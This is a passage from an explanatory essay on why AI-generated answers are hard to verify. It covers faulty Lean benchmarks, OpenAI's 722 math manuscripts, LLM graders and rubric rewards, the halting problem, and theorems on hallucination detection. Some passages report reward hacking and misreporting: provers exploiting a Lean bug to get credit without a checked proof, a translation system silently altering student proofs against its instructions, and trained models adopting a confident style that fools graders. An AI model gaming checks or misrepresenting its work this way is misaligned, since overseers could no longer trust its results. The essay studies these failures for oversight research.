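Lean's conventions can also make a statement look right but mean something else. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out that dividing 2 by 0 gives 0 in Lean, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when using whole numbers without negatives. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants, and found 4,833 possible faults. The computer could certify 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. These figures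 aren't error rates, because many of the problems appear in several variants.

One of the five benchmarks, miniF2F, has 488 problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 that nobody can prove as written, and others simplified so much that they are no longer as hard as the originals. A model still gets full credit for proving the simplified versions. In 2022 a reader had noticed a similar mistake in one of OpenAI's formal problems, which had an f where there should have been a g. Polu (2022), who worked on the project, agreed that the typo made the problem much easier and that the proof was valid for the statement as written.

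The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. They warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases the reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but a model can learn to exploit a bug without understanding it. If one attempt in a thousand triggers the bug by accident and earns full reward, training makes similar attempts more common.

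### A valid certificate for a wrong proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof with the correct factors, which certifies the theorem but not the faulty written argument.

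This happens because such systems revise the translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the result with the original. If the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by proving something else.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful to the student's meaning on about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038), but on about 19% of incorrect steps (22 of 117), which most needed checking. In 12 cases, the system silently corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product, because the statement would not otherwise run in Lean. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

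Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that a smooth solution can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker result. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in the code than in the paper.

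Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the main result stands, but the certificate doesn't cover the proof that mathematicians are reading. A student who learns a technique from the paper, or a researcher who reuses one of its intermediate results, has no guarantee that it works.

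### The 722 manuscripts

Each of the ten mathematical results OpenAI published in August 2026 had a Lean certificate, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, many without one. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could have problems.

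OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs or correcting claims in some of them. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the faults in an internal audit.

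The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but a count made after one day is a poor estimate of the real error rate. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results that Lean had not checked.

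Human checking is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. The article also quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell, who thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

So even in mathematics, where the strongest checker exists, a model can produce results faster than anyone formalises them. OpenAI's general warning and its description of the collection as raw research data help, but readers can't use them to work out which of the unverified proofs to doubt. Readers would need a separate confidence estimate for each manuscript, and rewarding a model for passing a proof checker doesn't make those estimates accurate.

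### Language models as graders

Checking whether a formal statement matches its question is partly a matter of interpretation, and developers often give this job to another language model. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that some systems that translate mathematics into Lean use such a judge in training or to filter their output. The judge in *FaithSieve* (2026) scores a translation using a rubric, a list of criteria that includes whether the translation refers to the same objects and keeps the direction of each implication. It accepts a translation only if the total score and every critical score are high enough.

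Developers can use the same two tools, a model grader and a rubric, to reward answers in subjects that have no tests or proofs. The simpler approach still uses an answer key. If the answer in the key is "heart attack" and the model writes "myocardial infarction", a program that compares the words gives no reward, but a language model can mark the answer correct. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models this way on exam-style questions in medicine, law, economics and other subjects, and generally reported better results than with exact matching. This extends verifiable rewards to new subjects, but mostly to questions with short answers.

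For longer answers, the grader uses a rubric written for the question. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the person to call an ambulance and two for asking which medicines they take, and deduct five for advising them to wait until morning. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the total points become the reward. Experiments in medicine, science and writing have generally found that this works better than asking the grader for one overall mark. But researchers usually measured the improvement with another model grader, often using similar rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that graders score highly.

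A good grader with a clear answer key accepts few wrong answers when the replies are ordinary, but graders accept replies designed to fool them much more often. Some graders have accepted a large share of replies that contained no answer, only an opening phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model can learn to produce such replies during training without anybody designing them.

### A rubric with a hallucination check

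A rubric lists what an answer should contain, and its author can't list everything a model might make up. A legal memo could meet nearly all the criteria and still cite a case that doesn't exist. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA covers this gap with a rule, separate from its rubrics, that gives no credit for material hallucinations.

Suppose a developer used this rule as a training reward. A memo has already earned S points, and one more supporting case would add g points, but the model is only partly sure that it remembers the case correctly. Without the hallucination check, and with a grader that doesn't look the case up, adding it costs nothing and might earn points. With a perfect check, the model keeps its points only if the case is real. If the chance of that is p, adding the case pays when

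p × (S + g) > S, or p > S/(S + g).

With 17 points already earned and one to gain, the threshold is 17/18, or 94%. The check therefore works like an error penalty of 17, much harsher than those Kalai and colleagues tested.

But the threshold depends on how many invented cases the check catches. Suppose it misses a share m of them, and the grader gives credit for those it misses. Adding the case then pays when

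(1 − p) × (1 − m) < g/(S + g).

If the check misses half of the invented cases, the threshold falls from 94% to 89%. If it misses 90%, the threshold is 44%, so the model should include even some cases that are more likely false than true. At 95%, adding any case raises the expected score, even one the model made up. A moderately good check is therefore enough to discourage most guesses, at least when there are many points to lose. When a memo has earned only two points, even a perfect check sets the threshold at only 67%.

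The missed cases also won't be spread evenly. A check that compares the memo with the documents supplied for the task should easily detect an invented quotation from a contract, but it may be worse at detecting a doubtful statement about the law that none of the documents mentions. A model trained against this check could become careful about quotations and stay overconfident about the law.

### Better graders or better-hidden errors

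Some evidence supports the optimists' expectation that graders will improve until they cover most of what people ask. OpenAI says flaws in benchmarks have recently become easier to detect because models can now inspect the tasks, tests and attempted solutions. In 74% of cases in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the fault categories the agents chose. Lean's developers and users have released a stricter proof checker that allows only a conservative set of assumptions. A grader can also have resources that the model it grades lacks, such as a search engine or the source documents, and it only has to check an answer, not find one.

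The opposing argument is that training will find whatever the grader misses. Suppose a model's ordinary answers are right 30% of the time and the grader accepts exactly those. In one reply out of a hundred, the model writes in a different style, with confident detail and plausible references. These replies are always wrong, but the grader accepts 60% of them. By the same formula as for rarely stated confidence levels, the push towards this style is

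0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.3),

or about 0.003. It is small but always in the same direction, and at first it grows as the style spreads. If training continues until every reply uses it, the average reward will have doubled from 30% to 60% while the share of right answers has fallen from 30% to zero.

In this example, the grader's accuracy on the untrained model's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained model's. At the start of training, only 0.6% of all replies are wrong ones that the grader accepts, so a developer who tested it on a few hundred replies might not notice a problem.

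Grading errors have this effect when they are consistent. If a grader accepts the same 5% of wrong answers every time, because they share a style or repeat a common misconception, the model can learn to produce answers like them. Accepting a random 5% would mainly slow training, since no particular kind of wrong answer would earn more reward than a right one. Consistent errors are likely when the grader and the model learned from similar text, since both may have picked up the same misconceptions.

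The optimists' case is therefore strongest when the grader has something the model lacks, such as an answer key, a source document or a reviewed test. It is weakest when the grader relies on its own memory or on how convincing an answer sounds, as in much of medicine, law and writing. A developer can find out which situation applies by having specialists check some of the trained model's answers, especially those with the highest rewards. The developer would have to check each subject separately and repeat the checks as training continues, because the errors the grader misses will change.

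## The halting problem and why no program can check every answer

A grader with better evidence and more computing time would miss fewer errors, but no amount of either would let a single program judge every answer correctly. The reason involves a question about computer programs that goes back to a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, but one that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until the total is negative runs forever. For many programs, nobody knows whether they stop. One such program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and which nobody has proved, is false.

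The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose there is a program, Predictor, that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program stops on that input.
2. Use it to build a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program p. Contrary runs Predictor to find out whether p would stop if p received its own text as input. If Predictor reports that p would stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Predictor reports that p would run forever, Contrary stops.
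3. Give Contrary its own text. If Predictor reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Predictor reports that it will run forever, Contrary stops.

Predictor is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on how Predictor works, because even a neural network or a vote among a thousand models is still a program. Another program might be right about this Contrary, but someone could build a different Contrary that it would get wrong.

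### From halting to checking

Suppose a checker could take any question and answer, always finish, and judge the answer correctly. Given the question "Does program p halt?" and the answer "yes", it would accept if p halts and reject if p runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses a similar reduction for writing answers, showing how to turn a hypothetical model that rarely errs on such questions into a program that solves the halting problem.

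The reduction uses only one kind of question, but the same difficulty affects more practical ones. Suppose we have any program p that doesn't delete files, and we add a line at the end that deletes your address book. The new program deletes the address book only if p halts. So no checker can judge every answer to "Will this program ever delete my address book?", a sensible question about code that a model has written.

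Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a checker uses coin tosses, always finishes, and has a better than even chance of being right on each question. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses and pick the more probable verdict, which would always be right.

### True answers that nobody can confirm

You can, in principle, easily confirm a true "yes" to a halting question by running the program until it stops. Waiting can't confirm a true "no", because a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. Computers have tested Goldbach's conjecture on more than a billion billion even numbers without finding an exception, but this doesn't show that a search for one would never end.

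Sometimes a proof can show whether a program halts. For example, a program that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until the total is negative never halts, because the total only grows. If a model writes such a proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean's can verify it.

But some true "no" answers have no proof in any given formal system. Suppose the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Suppose also that a program can list its axioms, and that it includes enough arithmetic to describe what programs do. If it could prove every true statement of the form "p never halts", the following procedure would solve the halting problem:

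- Run p for one step.
- Write out the next possible proof, going through them in order of length, and check whether it proves that p never halts.
- Repeat until p stops or a proof turns up.

If the system could prove every true statement about whether a program halts, a search through its proofs would eventually settle the question for any program. No program can solve the halting problem, so the system must leave some of these true statements unproved. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. Adding one of the missing statements as an axiom settles the question for that program, but the enlarged system meets the same conditions and so also leaves some true statements unproved.

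### When checking is harder than answering

Halting questions are hard to answer as well as to check. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, show that detecting a wrong answer can be strictly harder than solving the problem, even for someone who has a correct solution. (Bastounis and Hansen, another of the authors, also wrote the critique of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.)

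When a question has several right answers, knowing one of them may not be enough to check the others. For example, if the question is "name a prime number", knowing that 7 is correct doesn't tell you whether 91 is. A program can quickly find that 91 is 7 × 13, but for some questions no program can check every possible answer.

In the main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which may deliver the drug at different rates. The task is to choose how long to give each treatment so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the best choice is the second treatment alone, for 2 seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to 2 seconds is right.

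The difficulty comes from the ways a question can describe a number. It can write one half as "1/2", as "0.5", or as a program that calculates one half to whatever precision you request. In a simplified version of the example, the first rate is 1/2, and a program calculates the second rate by running another program, p. The second rate is 1/2 if p never stops, and 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ lower if p stops at step n.

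The question is trivial to answer, because "Use only the first treatment, for 2 seconds" is right whether or not the program p ever stops. But "Use only the second treatment, for 2 seconds" is right only if p never stops, so a program that could check this answer for every p would solve the halting problem. Having the first answer doesn't help check the second, because the first is right either way.

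Bastounis and colleagues use a different proof, because the problems they study are strictly easier than the halting problem. They show that if each dosage problem has only one wording, some program answers them all correctly. But any program that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers must give infinitely many wrong answers.

Roughly, someone can write a question that contains the model's own code and describes both rates as 1/2 while the model is working. Once the model has chosen its durations, the description slightly lowers the rate of a treatment the model chose to use, which makes its answer wrong. In MATLAB, such a question needs at most about 3,300 characters more than the model's program. A question that defeats a checker needs about 4,400 characters more than the model and the checker together.

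These results assume that the model always answers, accepts all equivalent wordings and can read questions of any length. Bastounis and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of an arbitrarily long string of zeros ending in 1. But current chatbots can read only a limited amount of text. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text take up about 4 megabytes. A question containing the whole model would therefore be about 3,500 times too long for a chatbot with a million-token limit. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs to include only the code that handles basic arithmetic, but a neural network may not have a separate part for that.

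When given short versions of the dosage problem, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude solved some of them but couldn't judge another proposed answer, even when they had a correct one to compare it with. These are a few selected examples from 2024, so they illustrate the difficulty but don't measure how common it is.

The paper also concludes that a checker can't be "almost sure", because for every randomised checker there is at least one of these questions on which it has no better than an even chance of being right. This is a worst-case result, so a checker could still correctly judge 95% of the answers that people actually give it.

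### What the theorems about generation prove

The best-known impossibility theorem about hallucination concerns writing answers rather than checking them. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer and a single program could compute all the correct answers. A model hallucinates if it gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

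The proof lists the models and then constructs a set of correct answers that makes each model wrong on at least one question. Here is a small version with three models.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer, by construction | no | yes | no |

The correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model A's, the correct answer to question 2 is the opposite of model B's, and so on. The same method works for an endless list that includes every model at every stage of its training, as long as a program can produce the list. If questions can have more than two possible answers, the correct answer to each question can also differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so that every model is wrong infinitely often.

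The theorem shows that any model would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers, but not that the facts of our world are such a set. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* quotes a stronger claim from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, that for any model there is a part of the real world it cannot learn. They justify this by treating the formal world as part of the real one. That reasoning works for some contrived questions, such as what a program will print if it runs the model on this very question and then changes the answer, but it gives no reason to expect errors about birthdays or drug doses.

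The theorem also allows a checker for any one formal world, since a program can compute the correct answers and another program can compare them with the model's. The theorem rules out a single model that learns every possible formal world from examples.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models can't prevent themselves from hallucinating, because a model that checks its own answers is still one program, so their construction applies to it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends this conclusion to a second model that corrects the first. But Xu and colleagues exempt models that use search engines, databases or calculators, since these tools supply information about the correct answers beyond the training examples. Most leading chatbots now have such tools.

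In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the broader claims that training data can never contain every fact, that finding the right fact and interpreting the user's intention are both undecidable, and that fact-checking can never be perfectly accurate.

Their proof about finding facts has a gap. It represents the search as a program that should accept only the correct string, and tries to use a test for this to decide whether any given program accepts a particular string. The test gives the wrong result if the program accepts that string along with others. Adding a first step that rejects all other strings repairs the proof, but it still applies to arbitrary programs and an unlimited collection of facts, whereas a search through a finite database always ends. They also argue that a model can't know where it will stop writing,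 but a chatbot with a maximum reply length always stops.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises Banerjee and colleagues' argument about detecting hallucinations as a reduction from the halting problem. This supports the claim that no checker can be right about everything, but it doesn't show that checkers must make mistakes on the questions people usually ask.

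### Are hallucinations inevitable?

These theorems don't rule out a perfect checker for the questions that arise in real life, because there are only finitely many of them. The checker can be a table of the correct verdicts, but someone has to find those verdicts first.

Even for very small programs, it can be hard to tell whether they will ever stop. Turing described a simple imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape. There are about 17 trillion possible machines with five internal states and two symbols. In 2024, a group of volunteers completed a computer-checked proof that if one of these machines stops when it starts on a blank tape, it does so within 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. A checker can now tell whether one of these machines stops by running it for that many steps.

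Even with a finite limit on questions, a particular checker can still fail. The program Contrary contains all of Predictor plus a few extra lines, so it is only slightly longer. A checker that is right about all programs up to a given length must therefore be at least about that long.

Another reply is that a checker may return "cannot tell". It could run a program for a million steps and spend a limited time searching for a proof that the program never halts. If neither gives a result, it returns "cannot tell". This checker always finishes and, if its proof system is sound, never gives a wrong answer.

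Bastounis and colleagues propose a similar remedy for their dosage problems. They show that a program can take a question and a time limit, then either give a correct answer with a proof or reply "I don't know". With enough time, it answers every dosage problem that has only one right answer. It needs the time limit because no program can always work out in advance which of these questions it would eventually answer. A developer therefore has to choose a limit and accept that the program will give up on some questions it could have answered with a little more time.

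#### Errors that are too rare to matter

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model may make infinitely many errors, but argue that these errors may almost never occur in practice. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question longer than 20 words makes infinitely many errors, but only about one question in a million is that long.

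There is a proof that some training method can reduce the chance of a hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are. In this method, the model memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question that people are likely to ask.

The proof assumes that all the training answers are acceptable, that the training questions follow the same distribution as the users' questions, and that there are enough of them. If nearly all questions had at most 20 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, the paper's formula would require more than 10³⁰ training examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest training a model this way. They note that further assumptions about language would reduce the data needed, but avoid them to keep their reply as general as possible.

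They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the training method, not computability theory. This is convincing for ordinary factual errors, but their second condition excludes the problem of uncovered questions.

The argument also applies less well to a checker that supplies training rewards. In the theorem, the probability of an error is fixed, but training makes answers that fool the checker more common.

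#### Avoiding errors by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They expect pretraining to produce errors on rare facts but think a finished model could avoid them. They also accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since no one can determine the answers to some questions.

A model may need much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out how far to trust its translation.

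Kalai and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. Their theorem applies once the model answers a question outside its training data, and even then it guarantees an error only in some formal world, whereas Kalai and colleagues ask whether a model states falsehoods in the actual world.

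*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes halting questions as a dilemma for a model, in which refusing to answer shows that it is incomplete and answering leads to hallucination. These outcomes are rarely equally bad for a user. A programmer who is told that a model can't determine whether some code will stop can add a time limit, but one who is wrongly assured that it will stop may not.

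A partial answer is often better than doubting everything or inventing details. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about talks between two countries, and about one country wanting a trade agreement, but not about the outcome. "I'm not certain about any of this" is too cautious, and an invented 15% cut in tariffs is a hallucination. The best reply includes the known facts and a statement that the outcome is unknown.

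Karpowicz also distinguishes between whether a statement is true and whether the evidence supports it. In the worst case, nothing inside a model can certify that a statement is true. But given an agreed set of evidence, a program can sometimes check whether an answer goes beyond it, and Karpowicz proves conditions under which it can.

### Cost usually comes first

Few everyday questions involve the halting problem. Far more often, a program could check the answer in principle but would take too long.

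*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) uses the example of finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. It is easy to measure a proposed route by adding up the distances. But confirming that it is the shortest by comparing it with every other route soon becomes impossible as the number of towns grows.

| Towns | Distances to add for one route | Possible routes | Time to compare them at a billion a second |
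|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 years |
| 30 | 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 140 trillion years |

Comparing every route is the slowest sensible method, and Sikka and Sikka say their figure for 20 towns assumes no shortcuts. A standard method that builds up the shortest partial routes takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n towns. At the same speed, this would take less than a second for 20 towns (about 420 million steps), but about 130,000 years for 60. Specialised software has proved that certain routes through tens of thousands of points are the shortest possible by ruling out large groups of alternatives at once, but no known method is quick for every map.

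How hard an answer is to check depends on what it claims. One example is enough to confirm that there is a route shorter than 500 kilometres, but confirming that there is no such route requires ruling out every possible one. The same asymmetry applies to halting questions and explains why the factors of 8,051 were so easy to check.

Even when a program can always settle a question, it may take too long to do so. Xu and colleagues give the example of Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition and comparison but not multiplication. A program can decide whether any such statement is true, but in the worst case the time needed grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the length of the statement and c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, a statement 100 symbols long could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with more than 300 digits.

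Sikka and Sikka argue that language models must hallucinate on any task that needs more computation than the model performs, and that a second model can't reliably check the result. They measured about 109 billion operations when a small Llama model processed a 17-token prompt. Comparing all the routes for 20 towns would take more than 500,000 times as many operations, even if each route needed only one.

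This limit applies to a single pass, but a model can perform many passes by writing out intermediate steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this is enough, because many tasks need far more steps than models have room for, but they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. A model with access to a computer can also write and run a program. For 20 towns, a program using the standard method would find the shortest route in about a second.

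When a full check would take too much computation, checking a weaker claim may be enough. Suppose route-planning software finds a route of 500 kilometres and also produces a proof that no route can be shorter than 490 kilometres. A checker can add up the distances and verify the proof without comparing all the routes. This confirms that the route is at most about 2% longer than the shortest one, which is accurate enough for most delivery companies, though it doesn't confirm that the route is the shortest.

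## Learning to detect false statements from examples

The halting problem limits even a checker that has an exact definition of the right answer. Most hallucination detectors have no such definition, because nobody can write out the rule that separates true statements from false ones. Developers instead train a program on examples and hope that it learns the rule. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when this can work in principle. It proves that a detector that learns only from true statements usually can't succeed, but that one that also sees false statements, labelled as false, always can. Both results are less practical than they sound, because the paper uses "succeed" in a special sense.

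### The detection game

The setup begins with a list of all possible statements and a list of candidate sets, each containing the statements that would be true in one possible world. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, as the truth. It also picks a set G, which stands for everything the language model would ever state. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement that isn't in K.

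The game then continues for infinitely many rounds. In each round, the adversary reveals one true statement. It can choose any order and repeat statements, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector may ask whether the model would make particular statements and whether those statements belong to particular candidate sets. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, and is never told whether the guess is right. The detector succeeds if, whatever the adversary chose, its guesses are all correct from some round onwards.

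Karbasi and colleagues give an example in which the statements are whole numbers and the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If the true statements are the even numbers, a model that states the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that states the multiples of 3 does.

They add, mistakenly, that no detector can succeed with these candidates. A detector can succeed by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. Shafer's lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), describe a learner that guesses "multiples of 6" after seeing 6, 18 and 60, and changes to "multiples of 2" when it sees 14. If the truth is the even numbers, the number 2 must eventually appear, after which the guess stays right. The detector then only has to check whether the model states an odd number. The mistake doesn't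 affect the paper's theorems.

### When true examples are not enough

A small change to the candidates makes the task impossible. Suppose an archive numbers its files from 1, and statement n is "The archive has a file numbered n." The true statements are either those numbered 1 to m, where m is the last file, or all of them if the archive never ends.

Suppose a model states that file 5,000 exists, and the detector has seen true examples only up to file 4,000. The archive may have no file 5,000, or it may have one that hasn't come up yet, and the examples so far are the same in both cases.

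For a single file, waiting helps, because a file that exists will appear sooner or later. But a model that states that every file number exists can defeat any detector. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. Reveal files 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this went on forever, the archive would be endless and the model would be right, so the detector must at some point report "no hallucination".
2. When it does, say after file 4,000, reveal file 4,000 over and over. If this went on forever, the archive would have exactly 4,000 files and the model would be wrong, so the detector must at some point report "hallucination".
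3. When it does, continue with files 4,001, 4,002 and so on until the detector changes its report again, then repeat the latest file, and keep alternating.

Every file number eventually appears, so the model is right, but the detector never settles on an answer.

The mathematician E. Mark Gold introduced the underlying problem in the 1960s and called it identification in the limit. In his version, a learner sees the same stream of true examples and has to work out which candidate is the truth. If the learner knows that the archive is finite, it can guess that the largest number so far is the last. This method fails if the archive could also be endless. A survey by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, gives Gold's general result that no learner can identify a collection containing all finite sets and at least one infinite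 set.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of candidate sets a learner can identify. Each candidate set L must have a "telltale", a finite group of statements from L that no smaller candidate within L fully contains. Once the learner has seen the telltale, it can guess L without the risk that the true set is one of those smaller candidates.

| Candidates | Telltale | Can a learner identify the truth? |
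|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 1, of 2, of 3, … | For multiples of i, the number i | Yes |
| {1, …, n} for every n | For {1, …, n}, the number n | Yes |
| {1, …, n} for every n, plus all whole numbers | None for all whole numbers, since any finite group also fits in some {1, …, n} | No |
| All whole numbers except one | None needed, since no candidate lies inside another | Yes |
| All whole numbers except one, plus all whole numbers | None for all whole numbers, since any finite group leaves out some number | No |

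*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out that the existence of telltales is not enough, because the learner also needs a way to find them.

The last two rows, which come from Shafer's examples and exercises, resemble proofreading. If exactly one statement on an endless list is false, a learner can find it by always guessing the first statement it hasn't yet seen among the true examples. This method fails if the list might contain no errors, because the missing statement may be true and just not have appeared yet.

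### Why detection is as hard as identification

In their main theorem, Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed with a collection of candidates exactly when a learner can identify the truth in that collection. They do this by turning a successful detector into a successful learner, and vice versa.

Suppose a learner identifies the truth, meaning that after some round its guess at the set of true statements is always right. In round t, the detector checks the first t statements on the list of all statements and reports a hallucination if the model would make one that isn't in the learner's current guess. If the model makes a false statement that is number 900 on the list, the detector will find it in every round from 900 onwards in which the guess is right. If the model makes no false statements, the detector reports no hallucinations once the guess is always right.

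Suppose we have a detector and want to identify the truth. We can treat each candidate set as if it were a model's output. The table shows how this works when the truth is the set of even numbers.

| Candidate | Contains every true example? | Detector's eventual report on a model that states this set |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 1 | Yes | Hallucination |
| Multiples of 2 | Yes | No hallucination |
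| Multiples of 3 | No, 2 is missing | Hallucination |
| Multiples of 4 | No, 2 is missing | No hallucination |

The examples rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out candidates that contain a false one, so only the even numbers pass both tests. In round t, the learner tests the first t candidates and guesses the first one that passes. The truth always passes, and every candidate listed before it eventually fails for good, so the learner settles on the truth.

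Writing true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that for any list of infinite candidate sets, a program can learn from true examples to write only new true statements from some point on. For the endless list with at most one error, a program that keeps writing larger numbers it hasn't seen before will make at most one mistake. But no detector can determine whether a model that states every number on the list has made a mistake. Writing is easier here because the writer can choose what to state, while the detector has to judge everything the model might state. The factors of 8,051 were the opposite case, since checking them was much easier than finding them.

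### Adding statements labelled false

In the second version of the game, the adversary goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. A simple detector now succeeds with every collection. It reports a hallucination if the model would make any statement labelled false so far, and otherwise reports none.

If the model makes no false statements, this detector is right from the first round. If the model makes one, the adversary must eventually label that statement false, and the detector is right from then on. In the archive example, if there are 4,000 files and the model states that every file number exists, the label "false" on file 4,001 is enough for the detector to report a hallucination. The detector never has to retract that report, because it rests on an actual error, but a later label could always force it to retract a report of "no hallucination".

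But this detector has learned only a list of known errors, so it can't recognise a false statement that nobody has labelled. To do that, it would need to know how statements are related. Someone who knows that archives number their files without gaps can infer from one false label on file 5,000 that all higher numbers are false too. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how Gold used this kind of knowledge. His learner guesses the infinite set until a false example rules it out, and then considers only the finite sets.

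The simple detector also depends on perfect labels. If an expert once labels a true statement false, the detector will report a hallucination for every model that makes this statement, and no later example will correct the error. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open question, which matters in practice because even the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study often misjudged claims. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) mentions Jain's 1994 model of identification, which allows infinitely many errors in the examples but limits how densely they occur.

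### What "in the limit" leaves out

The theorem gives no limit on how many labels a detector needs before it is right from then on, because the adversary can delay the first relevant false label for any number of rounds. The detector also gets no signal when it has finished learning. Lange and colleagues note that it is in general undecidable whether a learner has reached its final guess. Even after a million labels, a report of "no hallucination" may therefore be wrong.

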